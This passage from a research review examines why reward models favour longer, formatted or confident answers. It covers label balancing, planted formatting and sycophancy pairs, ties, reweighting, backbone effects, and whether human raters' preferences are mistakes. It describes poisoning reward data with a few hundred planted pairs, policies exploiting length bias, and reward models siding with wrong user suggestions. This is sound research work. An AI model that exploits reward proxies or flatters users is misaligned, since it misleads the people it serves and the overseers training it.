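On RLCD, the correlation between reward score and length barely fell, even though the longer answer was no longer preferred more often than the shorter one. A reward model's scores can therefore rise with length even when its training labels have no overall skew toward longer answers.

The training process or the backbone may not have created the preference for longer answers. RLCD's poor answers came from prompts with added instructions, such as to be unhelpful, so the reward model may have learned to recognise willingness to help. Among eight ordinary answers to one prompt, those that engage with the request will often be longer, so scores would rise with length even if length itself had no effect on them.

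The balancing may also have been too coarse. RLCD answers averaged 45 tokens, so a band of 10 tokens is wide. Within one band, the chosen answer might be nine tokens longer in some pairs and two tokens shorter in others, so the model could still learn a bias toward longer answers. Scoring counterfactual pairs with the balanced model would help decide between these explanations.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a similar case in the Skywork collection, where the prompt and chosen answer together averaged 623 tokens and the prompt and rejected answer averaged 707. The scores of a reward model trained on these pairs still correlated with length on a benchmark, with a coefficient of 0.533. The paper concludes that standard training picks up a "longer is better" rule even when the data contain no explicit preference for length.

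The averages don't establish that. A few very long rejected answers could produce them even if the longer answer won most comparisons. The correlation is also hard to interpret if it pools answers to different prompts, because training compares only answers to the same prompt. If prompts that need long answers tend to receive higher scores, the pooled correlation will be positive even without any length bias within a prompt.

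### Which pairs the reward model learns

To find out why length bias was so hard to remove, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes through the data and averaged the score difference between the chosen and rejected answers over the last four. For most pairs the average was near zero, so the models had learned little from them. In pairs with a large difference, the higher-scoring answer was usually the longer one, even when raters had chosen the other answer.

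The researchers suggest that a small set of "easy" pairs, in which length predicts the choice, has a disproportionate effect on training. But any reward model that relies on length would produce this pattern, whatever made it rely on length. Such a model gives very different scores to answers of very different lengths, and its ranking is correct if the longer answer was chosen and wrong otherwise.

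Removing the easy pairs is a better test. Singhal and colleagues did this by retraining on roughly the half of the data that the first model was least confident about. The correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Easy pairs may therefore explain much of the bias on Stack, but they explain little on the other two datasets.

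### From labels to longer answers

PPO lengthened the average WebGPT answer from 100 tokens to 230, and almost all of the gain in reward came from the added length. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers from before and after PPO within 20-token length bands, only 2% of the increase in reward remained. On RLCD, 27% remained, and on Stack, 53%.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

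$$R=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}}{L}-1\right|.$$

On WebGPT, where the target length *L* was 156 tokens, training on the length-only reward produced answers that beat the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for training on the learned reward. The length-only reward did slightly better than the learned reward on Stack (59% against 58%) and RLCD (64% against 63%).

AI judges made these comparisons and may have favoured longer answers, but that cannot fully explain the result. The length-only model's WebGPT answers averaged 118 tokens. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetitive filler, so the easiest remaining way to write more was to be more descriptive. The near-tie suggests that, by these judges' assessments,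 training on the learned rewards improved answers little more than training towards a target length did.

On Stack, balancing also shortened the language model's answers. PPO with the balanced reward model reduced their average length from 203 tokens to 148, while standard PPO raised it to 257. The judges preferred the shorter answers to those from standard PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD, where balancing had hardly changed the reward model, answers grew from 59 tokens to 82 with the balanced reward model and to 94 with standard PPO.

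### Pairing answers across prompts

Singhal and colleagues had more success adding pairs than removing them. They labelled a prompt's own rejected answer as better than an answer chosen for another prompt. Adding 25% more pairs of this kind lowered the correlation with length to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, with no loss of accuracy. The added pairs probably weaken the preference for longer answers, although the method does not target length. Chosen answers tend to be longer, so the longer answer in an added pair will more often be labelled worse.

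Liu and colleagues developed the idea further in *RRM*. For each prompt, they borrowed the chosen and rejected answers from two other prompts and combined these four with the prompt's own two. This produced eight new pairs in which one of the prompt's own answers beats a borrowed one, and six in which two borrowed answers tie because neither addresses the prompt. The new pairs include every answer whether or not its original rater liked it, so length and formatting no longer predict the winner.

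Most of the new pairs were too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues ran their original model on a random half of them and kept only those for which its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. These and the 700,000 original pairs made 2.4 million training examples. The model read both answers at once and predicted which was better, so it was not a reward model in the usual sense.

Among 64 candidate answers, the original model's highest-scoring answers averaged 2,992 characters and the retrained model's averaged 1,770. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although it fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on the reasoning questions. Leaving out the ties barely changed the length of answers from a language model trained on the preferences, so the pairs whose losing answer was irrelevant must have caused most of the reduction in length.

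This is further evidence that the make-up of the training pairs affects length bias, but the new pairs also taught the model to check whether an answer addresses the prompt, which may explain some of the improvement. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that training on the extended data removes the influence of surface features. However, a flexible network could ignore length whenever an answer is irrelevant and still reward it when both answers address the prompt. The original pairs would teach it to do this because they remain in the data with their original skew.

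### Planting a preference for bold text and lists

Researchers can remove a skew from the labels to test whether the labels were sustaining a bias, or add one to test whether labels can create it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added a skew to UltraFeedback, an AI-labelled dataset. They kept 71,600 pairs with a clear difference in quality scores, then deleted those that contained the format under study. They added a few pairs in which a response with bold text or a list beat the same response without that formatting, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the mixture.

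The test for each reward model used 200 pairs of responses that differed only in format. An unbiased model should choose the formatted version about half the time.

| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version chosen | List version chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

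If the percentages of pairs with planted labels are shares of the 71,600 pairs, about 100 such pairs raised the preference for lists from 51.0% to 71.5%, and about 500 raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88.0%. Nothing else in the training changed, so the planted labels caused these increases.

These figures do not show amplification, because the model favored lists less strongly than its labels did. The list won every planted pair, and the researchers had removed lists from the rest of the data, so a perfect fit would choose the list 100% of the time. The model chose it 77.5% of the time. The same 500 pairs would probably have less effect in ordinary data, where formatted answers sometimes lose.

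Because of the thresholding effect, the win rates are also a poor measure of the size of the bonus. A rise from 61% to 88% means that the model rewarded bold text more consistently, but not necessarily by a larger amount.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the reward model still favoured bold text 57.5% of the time after they had deleted every example of it from the training data. With 200 test pairs, the margin of error is about seven points, so this is only weak evidence that the bias has a source other than the labels on bold text, such as the backbone. In another of their experiments, a reward model whose training data included formatted responses chose bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. Deleting every pair with either format reduced these figures to 49.0% and 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from a model with no preference.

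The deletion removed 57% of the pairs and lowered accuracy in all four categories of RewardBench. On safety, for example, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.5%. Like length balancing, the deletion removed useful information about quality along with the bias.

### Planting a bias of known strength

The clearest test for amplification would be to plant a surface feature that wins, say, 55%, 60% and 70% of comparisons, then plot the bonus the reward model learns against the bonus the labels support. No published experiment appears to have done this with a reward model built on a language model. *RRM* planted the opening "Sure, here is the response:" on 10% of chosen answers and no rejected ones. Because the feature never lost a comparison, the labels supported an unlimited bonus, as they did for Zhang and colleagues' lists. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025)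 reversed 6.56% of the labels in a dataset to favour longer answers and, in a separate experiment, 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. Its aim was to detect the altered labels, not to measure how strongly a reward model learned from them.

The sycophancy experiment in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* comes closest. The researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 20%, 40% or 80% of the pairs in the HelpSteer3 dataset. In 30%, 50% or 70% of those altered pairs, the phrase was on the chosen answer. After training, they measured accuracy on ordinary test pairs and again with the phrase added to every rejected answer. Adding the phrase should lower accuracy if the reward model favors it and raise accuracy if the model penalizes it. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for standard reward model training.

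| Pairs with the phrase | On the chosen answer 30% of the time | 50% of the time | 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +5.5 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| 40% | +2.9 | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| 80% | +8.4 | −1.0 | −6.7 |

The direction of the bias depended on the labels. When the phrase appeared mostly in losing answers, the reward model learned to score answers containing it lower. When the phrase was equally common in winning and losing answers, adding it changed accuracy by only a point or two.

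The strength of the bias is harder to judge. Since the researchers placed the phrase without regard to content, a perfect fit would add ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 to the score of an answer with the phrase in the 70% condition and subtract 0.85 in the 30% condition. These values are the same whether the phrase appears in 20% of pairs or 80%. The paper reports accuracies, not score differences, so the learned bonus is unknown, but a rough comparison is possible. For a calibrated model with 86% accuracy and score differences normally distributed around zero, adding 0.85 to the score of every rejected answer would lower accuracy by about 11 points, and subtracting 0.85 would raise it by about 7.

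The biggest changes in the table are a fall of 6.7 points and a rise of 8.4, both with the phrase in 80% of pairs, and most of the others are much smaller. There is no clear sign that the reward model exaggerated the planted preference, and with fewer examples it seems to have learned less than the labels supported. This is weak evidence, because the paper gives a single accuracy for each setting, and overconfident scores could hide a larger bonus. Unlike length, a fixed phrase has no connection with quality, so the experiment leaves out the confounding that complicates length.

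Moya and colleagues did plot learned against predicted strength, but in linear models with artificial features. The learned weight on surface features matched their formula, and a more exact version was needed only when score differences were large. They also varied the data by adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in surface features and have a randomly assigned winner. If α is the share of ordinary pairs, and surface features vary five times as much in the ties as in the ordinary pairs (measured by variance), the weight on those features should shrink to at most

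$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+5(1-\alpha)}$$

of its original size. Making a quarter of the data ties would cut it to 37.5% or less, and the simulations agreed with the formula.

Ties also worked in the hotel experiment, in which a language model had learned to rely on details such as lobby size. When the researchers reversed the correlation between those details and a hotel's value, the model trained with ties chose the better hotel 87% of the time, up from 64%. Its accuracy under the original correlation stayed at 92%. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues show that a tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, and that its effect generally grows with the gap between the two scores. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues could discard most of their added pairs.

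### Reweighting the same pairs

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweighted the preference pairs without changing the answers or the labels. They trained a reward model from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma backbone on the Skywork collection, then estimated how giving each pair more weight would affect the model's errors on the RM-Bench benchmark. They used these estimates to calculate a new weight for every pair and trained again.

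RM-Bench contains correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The longer or more formatted answer is correct in the easy comparisons and incorrect in the hard ones. The researchers chose the weights to make the model worse at the easy comparisons and better at the hard ones.

| RM-Bench comparisons | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (style favours the correct answer) | 87.6% | 73.6% |
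| Normal (both answers in the same style) | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard (style favours the incorrect answer) | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank from 45 points to 17, while accuracy at equal style hardly changed, so the model relied less on style without becoming much worse at recognising correct answers. The same human and AI labels can produce a strong style bias or a much weaker one, depending on how much weight each pair gets.

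The same weights, without recalculation, also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly in a Llama model. This suggests that the weights reflect something about the pairs and not just something specific to one network. But Wang and colleagues calculated the weights from RM-Bench, so the improvement on that benchmark partly reflects fitting to the test. Accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points.

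Wang and colleagues attribute the bias both to the data, in which style does predict the winner, and to a learning process that exploits this. Their experiment cannot show how much each contributed, because new weights could offset a preference from the backbone just as well as one from the labels. The retraining by Bharadwaj and colleagues, who added pairs in which the biased version lost, has the same limitation.

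### Finding the cause in a particular model

Zhang and colleagues showed that 500 preference pairs can make a reward model favour bold text, but biased labels may not be the reason a given commercial reward model favours it. That model has a different backbone and far more data, its developer may have already corrected for formatting, and outsiders can rarely inspect its preference pairs.

Experiments on the labels a model learned from are more informative about that model. Examples include Singhal and colleagues' balancing and Movva and colleagues' reversal of 1,000 Chatbot Arena labels about refusals. Both groups had trained the reward model themselves. To get the same evidence about a deployed model, its developer would have to remove the skew from its own data, retrain from the same backbone, and check that the new model could still recognise good answers.

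The developer would also need to compare the size of the score differences before and after retraining, because even a much smaller length bonus can make the reward model score the longer of two otherwise equal answers higher every time.

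## Experiments that keep the labels and change the model

Researchers can also keep the preference pairs the same and change the reward model's backbone, its size, or the random seed, which fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Identical labels cannot by themselves explain why two reward models differ. If one model adds 0.2 for length and the other adds 0.6, at least one of them differs by at least 0.2 from any single bonus that the labels support.

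But the bonuses that best fit the labels may differ between models, since length is a more useful proxy for a backbone that cannot judge accuracy. Comparing models also cannot show where a bias comes from if they all have it.

### Values that come with the backbone

Christian and colleagues studied ten leading public reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They used 54 versions of a question, half asking for the greatest thing ever and half for the worst. Each model scored 263 one-word answers that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships.

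For the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. A model that just gave familiar words high scores would not show this reversal. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring words in the whole vocabulary, the Gemma models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models had an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

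The difference was present before reward training. Christian and colleagues measured how likely the Gemma and Llama language models were to give each word as an answer, and found the same difference in both the instruction-tuned versions and the purely pretrained ones.

The ten public models had learned from different data, so the researchers also trained their own models on the same pairs with the same settings. On about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed at first, then stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. On subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, more data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely overcome it.

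That figure does not apply to all reward models. Those built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and they still differed from Llama's at the largest amount of data. Two public reward models from another group still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included a penalty designed to preserve the backbone's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values.

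### Whether length and confidence preferences carry over

These results concern values, and length may behave differently. Raters seldom have to choose between "love" and "freedom" in ordinary preference pairs, so their labels do little to correct preferences inherited from the backbone. Nearly every pair differs in length, so training has many more chances to replace an inherited preference about length. Hedging falls in between, since it appears in only some pairs.

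Christian and colleagues' word scores contain a hint about formatting. When they compared the smallest Gemma model with a small Llama model, the answer that most distinguished Gemma was the pair of asterisks that begins bold text, ahead of even "Love". This difference nearly disappeared in larger Gemma models. The models compared were instruction-tuned, so the difference may have come from that tuning rather than from pretraining. The comparison also concerns how a language model begins a one-word answer, which is very different from how a reward model scores a page of bold headings.

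A backbone could also affect a reward model's length bias indirectly, by making it prefer the backbone's own style. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank answers from their own backbone, or from closely related models, slightly higher than other reward models do. The pattern remained after the researchers separated the models by training data. If a backbone tends to write long, confident answers, a reward model built on it might favour such answers simply because they resemble the backbone's own.

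Fein and colleagues examined this kind of familiarity with ten language models. They measured how likely each model was to produce an answer, relative to the other models, and correlated this with the answer's reward score. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each of the five reward models had some between 0.2 and 0.4 in absolute value. These correlations could come from the backbones, but also from the preference data, which contain text from the same model families.

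This evidence includes no direct measurements of a backbone's length or confidence preferences before preference training, but an experiment on other biases offers a useful design. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained each of two pretrained language models on each of two instruction datasets, using three random seeds per combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as changing a decision when the same facts are worded differently. Models with the same backbone had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The experiment did not include reward models, but researchers could train different reward model backbones on the same preference datasets and score counterfactual pairs that differ only in length or confidence.

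### What changes with the random seed

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), an early Google study, showed that even the seed used in pretraining can matter. The researchers pretrained T5, a small language model, five times at each of three sizes. The five runs used the same body of web text but started from different random weights and saw different samples of the text. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models of each size for each task.

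The models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models often disagreed about which of 16 new summaries was best. Two models with the same pretraining seed chose the same summary 56.7% of the time, while two with different pretraining seeds did so 40.0% of the time. Random choices would match 6.3% of the time.

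The models also overrated the summaries they selected. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored that summary 2.21 higher than an average one. Models with the same pretraining seed scored it 1.96 higher, and models with a different seed scored it 1.68 higher. About a quarter of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to the selecting model and its backbone. The reward models disagreed even more during reinforcement learning, as the language model produced answers less like those in the preference data.

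Changing only the order of the training examples also changes a reward model's scores. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders and found that their scores varied widely on a small share of the pairs. Neither study measured how much the bonus for length or confidence varied between seeds. A small difference between two backbones, each trained once, could therefore be due to chance.

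### Errors that survive averaging

Averaging the scores of an ensemble of reward models, like averaging raters' labels, reduces independent errors but not shared ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the ensemble grows, the language model produced by policy optimisation converges on the one that the average reward favours, so any bias in that average remains.

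Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models with ensembles for picking the best of 64 summaries. Summaries picked by a single large reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when they shared a pretraining seed and 90.0% when their pretraining seeds differed. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same labels, so it may have missed errors it shared with the models being tested.

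Some biases remained even when the pretraining seeds differed. After reinforcement learning with the averaged scores, summaries were twice as long. In a chatbot experiment on HH-RLHF data, the share of answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%.

A shared error must come from something the models have in common, such as the labels, the web text used for pretraining, the network design, or the training method, which tends to learn easy features first.

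The labels are a plausible source of the length bias in summaries, since preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones. Policy optimisation could have enlarged that small preference even if the reward models did not amplify it. The labels are a less obvious source of the bias towards lists, which were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that different reward models can make the same mistake when they extrapolate to answers far from their training data. Shared pretraining could encourage this, but their experiment could not test that possibility because every backbone was pretrained on the same text.

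In a third task, Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained models to judge whether a news summary was consistent with its source. Optimising against those scores made summaries shorter and less specific, with fewer numbers. Whether outputs became longer or shorter therefore depended on the training task, although a short summary also has fewer claims to get wrong.

### Biases in current reward models

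Three of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested came from the same Skywork-V2 training pipeline but had different backbones. A fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, had the same Llama 3.1 8B backbone as one of the Skywork models but was trained differently. These four make it possible to compare a change of backbone with a change of training.

To test the effect of length, the researchers used school mathematics problems. They compared a wrong solution with a correct one of similar length, then with a wordier version of the correct one. The wordier versions averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the originals. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

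| Reward model | Correct answer made wordier | Correct answer hedged | Wrong answer chosen after the user suggests it | Correlation of preferred confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | −7.5 | −27.1 | 30.8% | 0.35 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | −13.9 | −23.1 | 23.7% | 0.18 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | −30.6 | 43.1% | 0.07 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −25.0 | −22.6 | 58.3% | 0.27 |
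| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa (older) | +34.2 | −9.4 | 63.3% | 0.00 |

The four newer models, trained to avoid length bias, all penalised wordy correct solutions, and all five models penalised hedging. The hedging penalty was smallest for the older model, but that model's accuracy was close to guessing on many of these questions, so it had less room to fall.

For length, training seems to matter more than the backbone. The wordiness penalty differs by 17.5 points between the two Llama models, which were trained differently, and by 6.4 points between the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, which have different backbones. For agreement with a wrong suggestion, the corresponding differences are 27.5 and 7.1 points. For hedging, they are 4.5 and 4.0 points, too close to favour either explanation.

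For the last column, the researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to an answer and checked whether the label that scored best matched the reward model's success on the question. The two Llama models had the strongest correlations despite their different training, so the backbone may affect how well a reward model links stated confidence to correctness, even if training has more influence on how it treats length.

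This evidence is only suggestive, because Fein and colleagues tested one finished model of each kind, and the Allen Institute's training differed from Skywork's in more than its labels. Each model's sycophancy figure also covers only the questions it otherwise got right, so the set of questions differed between models.

### Larger backbones and length

The largest comparison of backbone sizes is *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, using users' votes as the labels. They then compared how strongly the votes and the models' choices each correlated with answer length and formatting marks.

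The models' choices correlated with both features more strongly than the votes did, but these correlations tended to weaken with larger models and more training data. Early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs in which the longer answer had more votes and 57% on the others. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly stable, while accuracy on the second rose. The researchers conclude that the models relied too heavily on style at first.

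The thresholding effect could produce nearly the same figures. Suppose the longer answer wins 59.6% of comparisons, as in Singhal and colleagues' Stack Exchange sample, and a perfectly calibrated model adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer answer. The model also detects other differences between answers, which have a standard deviation of 1.3 in log-odds. It would be right in about 81% of pairs in which the longer answer won and 59% of the rest. Its choices would correlate with length at 0.30, compared with 0.19 for the votes, even though it gives length exactly the right weight. This gap would also shrink as the model learned to detect more about quality, and it did shrink with larger models and more data.

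When the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter models each picked the best of 256 answers, the larger one picked shorter answers on average, and the picks became shorter as training continued. The same votes can thus produce a stronger or weaker preference for length, depending on the size of the backbone and the amount of training.

Fein and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Across a varied set of test answers, the correlation between score and length was 0.47 for the smallest Skywork model, 0.30 for the larger Qwen version and 0.27 for the Llama one. These figures pool answers to different prompts, so they measure bias imperfectly. But the two larger models have similar correlations despite their different backbones, which suggests that size may matter more here than model family.

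Backbones of similar size also differ in how well they learn from preferences. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models trained from 40 backbones on the same data. Choosing the best backbone improved benchmark performance by up to 14% over a Llama model of similar size. The paper did not measure surface features, but such differences in ability could give two reward models different length bonuses even if neither backbone favoured long answers beforehand.

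## Whether preferring length and confidence is a mistake

If a developer traces a reward model's length bonus to its raters, whether to remove the bonus still depends on whether the raters were wrong to prefer the longer answers. If they were right, the reward model is working as intended.

### Three ways a label can be wrong

A choice can be wrong only relative to a standard, and researchers who call a preference a bias do not always say which standard they are using. Three standards matter for preference labels.

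- Reflection: the rater would make the same choice after more thought and with more information.
- Purpose: the chosen answer does more to help with what the user was trying to do.
- Truth and safety: the chosen answer is more accurate, or less likely to cause harm.

A rater's label can be right by one standard and wrong by another. Suppose a driver at a petrol station asks a chatbot what tyre pressure a rental car needs. One answer explains tyre pressure in 600 accurate words and gives the right figure near the end. The other gives the right figure in one sentence but wrongly adds that it applies to every car from that manufacturer. A rater chooses the long answer. The label is right by the standard of truth but wrong by the standard of purpose, because the driver needed one number quickly and the false remark would have done no harm. A rater who values thoroughness might make the same choice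 again, while another might switch after considering the driver's situation.

### The case that these are real preferences

Zhao and colleagues designed their method to remove the link between length and reward, but they concede that human preference may really correlate with length. They note that people tend to rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and that users sometimes ask for long answers.

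Users of a health chatbot gave a similar account in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025). In one of its studies, 11 participants tried a version that wrote long answers and asked clarifying questions. They often scanned the answers, but when the researchers asked about length, they tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive ones. It can be reasonable to want a complete answer and only scan it, as people do with reference books. But participants did not always notice the clarifying questions, which the chatbot needed them to answer to give relevant advice, so the length they valued may have made it less useful to them. Six participants preferred another version with shorter answers and three preferred the longer one, although the versions also differed in other ways.

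Preferring confidence can be reasonable because a firm, correct answer is easier to use. Suppose that users check an answer only when it is hedged, that checking takes five minutes, and that acting on a wrong answer wastes an hour. If 98% of the answers are right, users who skip the check lose 1.2 minutes on average, so the firm answer is better. If only 80% are right, they lose 12 minutes, so the hedged answer is better. Under these assumptions, preferring confidence helps users as long as fewer than about 8% of the answers are wrong.

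However, people do not always favour longer answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared people with AI judges on SciArena, a collection of judgments about answers to scientific questions. All the AI judges showed a length bias, while the people had no reliable preference about length.

Some recorded preferences are also too unstable to count as settled tastes. When raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated comparisons, they chose the same answer in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of 29 cases (59%) where they had called it slightly better. The second result is hard to distinguish from chance. If length mostly affects close decisions, it may determine many labels that the rater would not repeat.

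### Longer explanations and misplaced trust

Someone who enjoys detail isn't mistaken about anything, so a preference like this is harder to test for error than a stated belief. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a language model's answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. A person who gave a wrong answer a 90% chance of being right would have misjudged it.

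In the main experiment, 179 participants saw explanations in three tones ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") and three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. Each question appeared about equally often in all nine combinations, so neither length nor tone indicated whether the answer was correct.

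Participants trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones. The data were 25 times as likely if length affected trust as if it did not (a Bayes factor of 25). But the longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where guessing gives 0.50. The statistical test gave more support to there being no real difference between the two.

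If trust should depend on whether an answer is correct, the extra trust in this experiment was therefore a mistake. Trusting longer explanations could still be sensible where correct answers tend to come with them, because length would then be a usable sign of quality. The participants also never chose between two answers, so the study does not measure how often misplaced trust leads to a wrong preference label.

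Tone affected trust even more clearly than length did, and trusting it helped when it matched the model's internal confidence, the probability the model assigns to its own answer. That probability separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (0.75 to 0.78 on the same scale), while people who read the models' ordinary explanations managed only 0.59 to 0.60. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates from cases where the tone happened to match the internal confidence. These estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy than those from readers of the ordinary explanations, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better.

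The participants interpreted "I am sure" the same way throughout. Trusting the phrase helped them when the tone reflected the model's knowledge but misled them when the tone was arbitrary. Whether raters are wrong to reward confidence therefore depends partly on which answers developers show them.

The matched tone made participants' trust better calibrated but did not improve their own answers to the exam questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know enough to replace it.

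### Programmers who preferred wrong answers

In an early study of ChatGPT, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), people sometimes chose wrong answers. Twelve programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers. They could run code and search the web, but could not look up the same question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes and judged about five questions, which produced 56 rated pairs.

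Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were incorrect. They failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time.

The 77% figure sounds worse than it is because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. Someone who ignored correctness would have picked a wrong answer in about 63% of the cases where they preferred ChatGPT. With about 20 such cases, the difference between 63% and 77% is only three answers. If participants judged all eight questions equally often, they chose ChatGPT's answer in roughly 15 of the 35 pairs where it was wrong, so they still rejected the wrong answer more often than they chose it.

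Participants' reasons are stronger evidence of error than the percentages are. Ten of the 12 named correctness as the main factor in their preferences, so choosing an incorrect answer was a mistake by their own standard. Seven said that ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and readable explanations had led them to believe an incorrect answer. Six blamed a lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missing errors in answers about it.

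Some participants also had stylistic preferences that were not mistakes. Four liked ChatGPT's structured and polite style, and one of the 12 said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Two others preferred the casual style of the human answers.

The study is weaker evidence about length itself. In a larger sample of 517 questions, ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens and the human ones 214, and the researchers judged 77% of ChatGPT's answers wordy. The participants rated the human answers as more concise and usually preferred them, but the study did not vary length separately from tone or structure. It also used the free version of ChatGPT from 2023, so its error rate, 52% of answers in the larger sample, does not describe current models.

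### Clinicians' choices and patient safety

*Preferred, Not Safer* found that preferred clinical answers tended to be longer. It has much more data, with more than 736 clinicians making 26,804 choices between answers from 13 language models. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, where a negative score means a clinically meaningful failure.

For 5,168 of the comparisons, the researchers could check the clinician's choice against the scores that clinician gave the two answers. The table, calculated from the rates they report, shows how the chosen answer's score compared with the rejected one's.

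| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Clinicians therefore rarely chose an answer they had scored as less safe. The paper stresses that in 39% to 46% of choices, depending on the criterion, the chosen answer was not scored as safer, but nearly all of those were ties. Choosing the clearer or fuller of two equally safe answers is not a mistake.

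The scores may also understate the problem. A clinician who liked an answer may have scored it more generously, and a danger the clinician missed would not have affected the choice or the score. Independent reviews or patient outcomes would be a better test, but the study had neither for these comparisons.

The evidence that people prefer less safe answers is weak, and it comes from comparing whole models. The correlation between how strongly clinicians preferred a model and how harmless they rated it was −0.14 among longer answers and +0.25 among shorter ones. With so few models, the −0.14 could easily be due to chance.

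The corresponding figures for accuracy differ more, at 0.62 for shorter answers and 0.01 for longer ones. Clinicians may find it harder to recognise accuracy in a long answer. But the models did not all answer the same cases, and long answers may have been more common for difficult cases. About half of the scores for longer answers were failures on harmlessness, compared with 23% for shorter answers.

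The researchers also compared how well different features predicted the choices, using a measure of fit on which zero means no better than chance. Ratings of accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588, which the researchers present as evidence that surface features slightly outweigh safety. But clarity and completeness are the clinicians' own ratings, and an unclear or incomplete answer can harm a patient. The two groups of features also overlap heavily. All the features combined scored only 0.731, so each group explains most of what the other does.

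### What people think after using an answer

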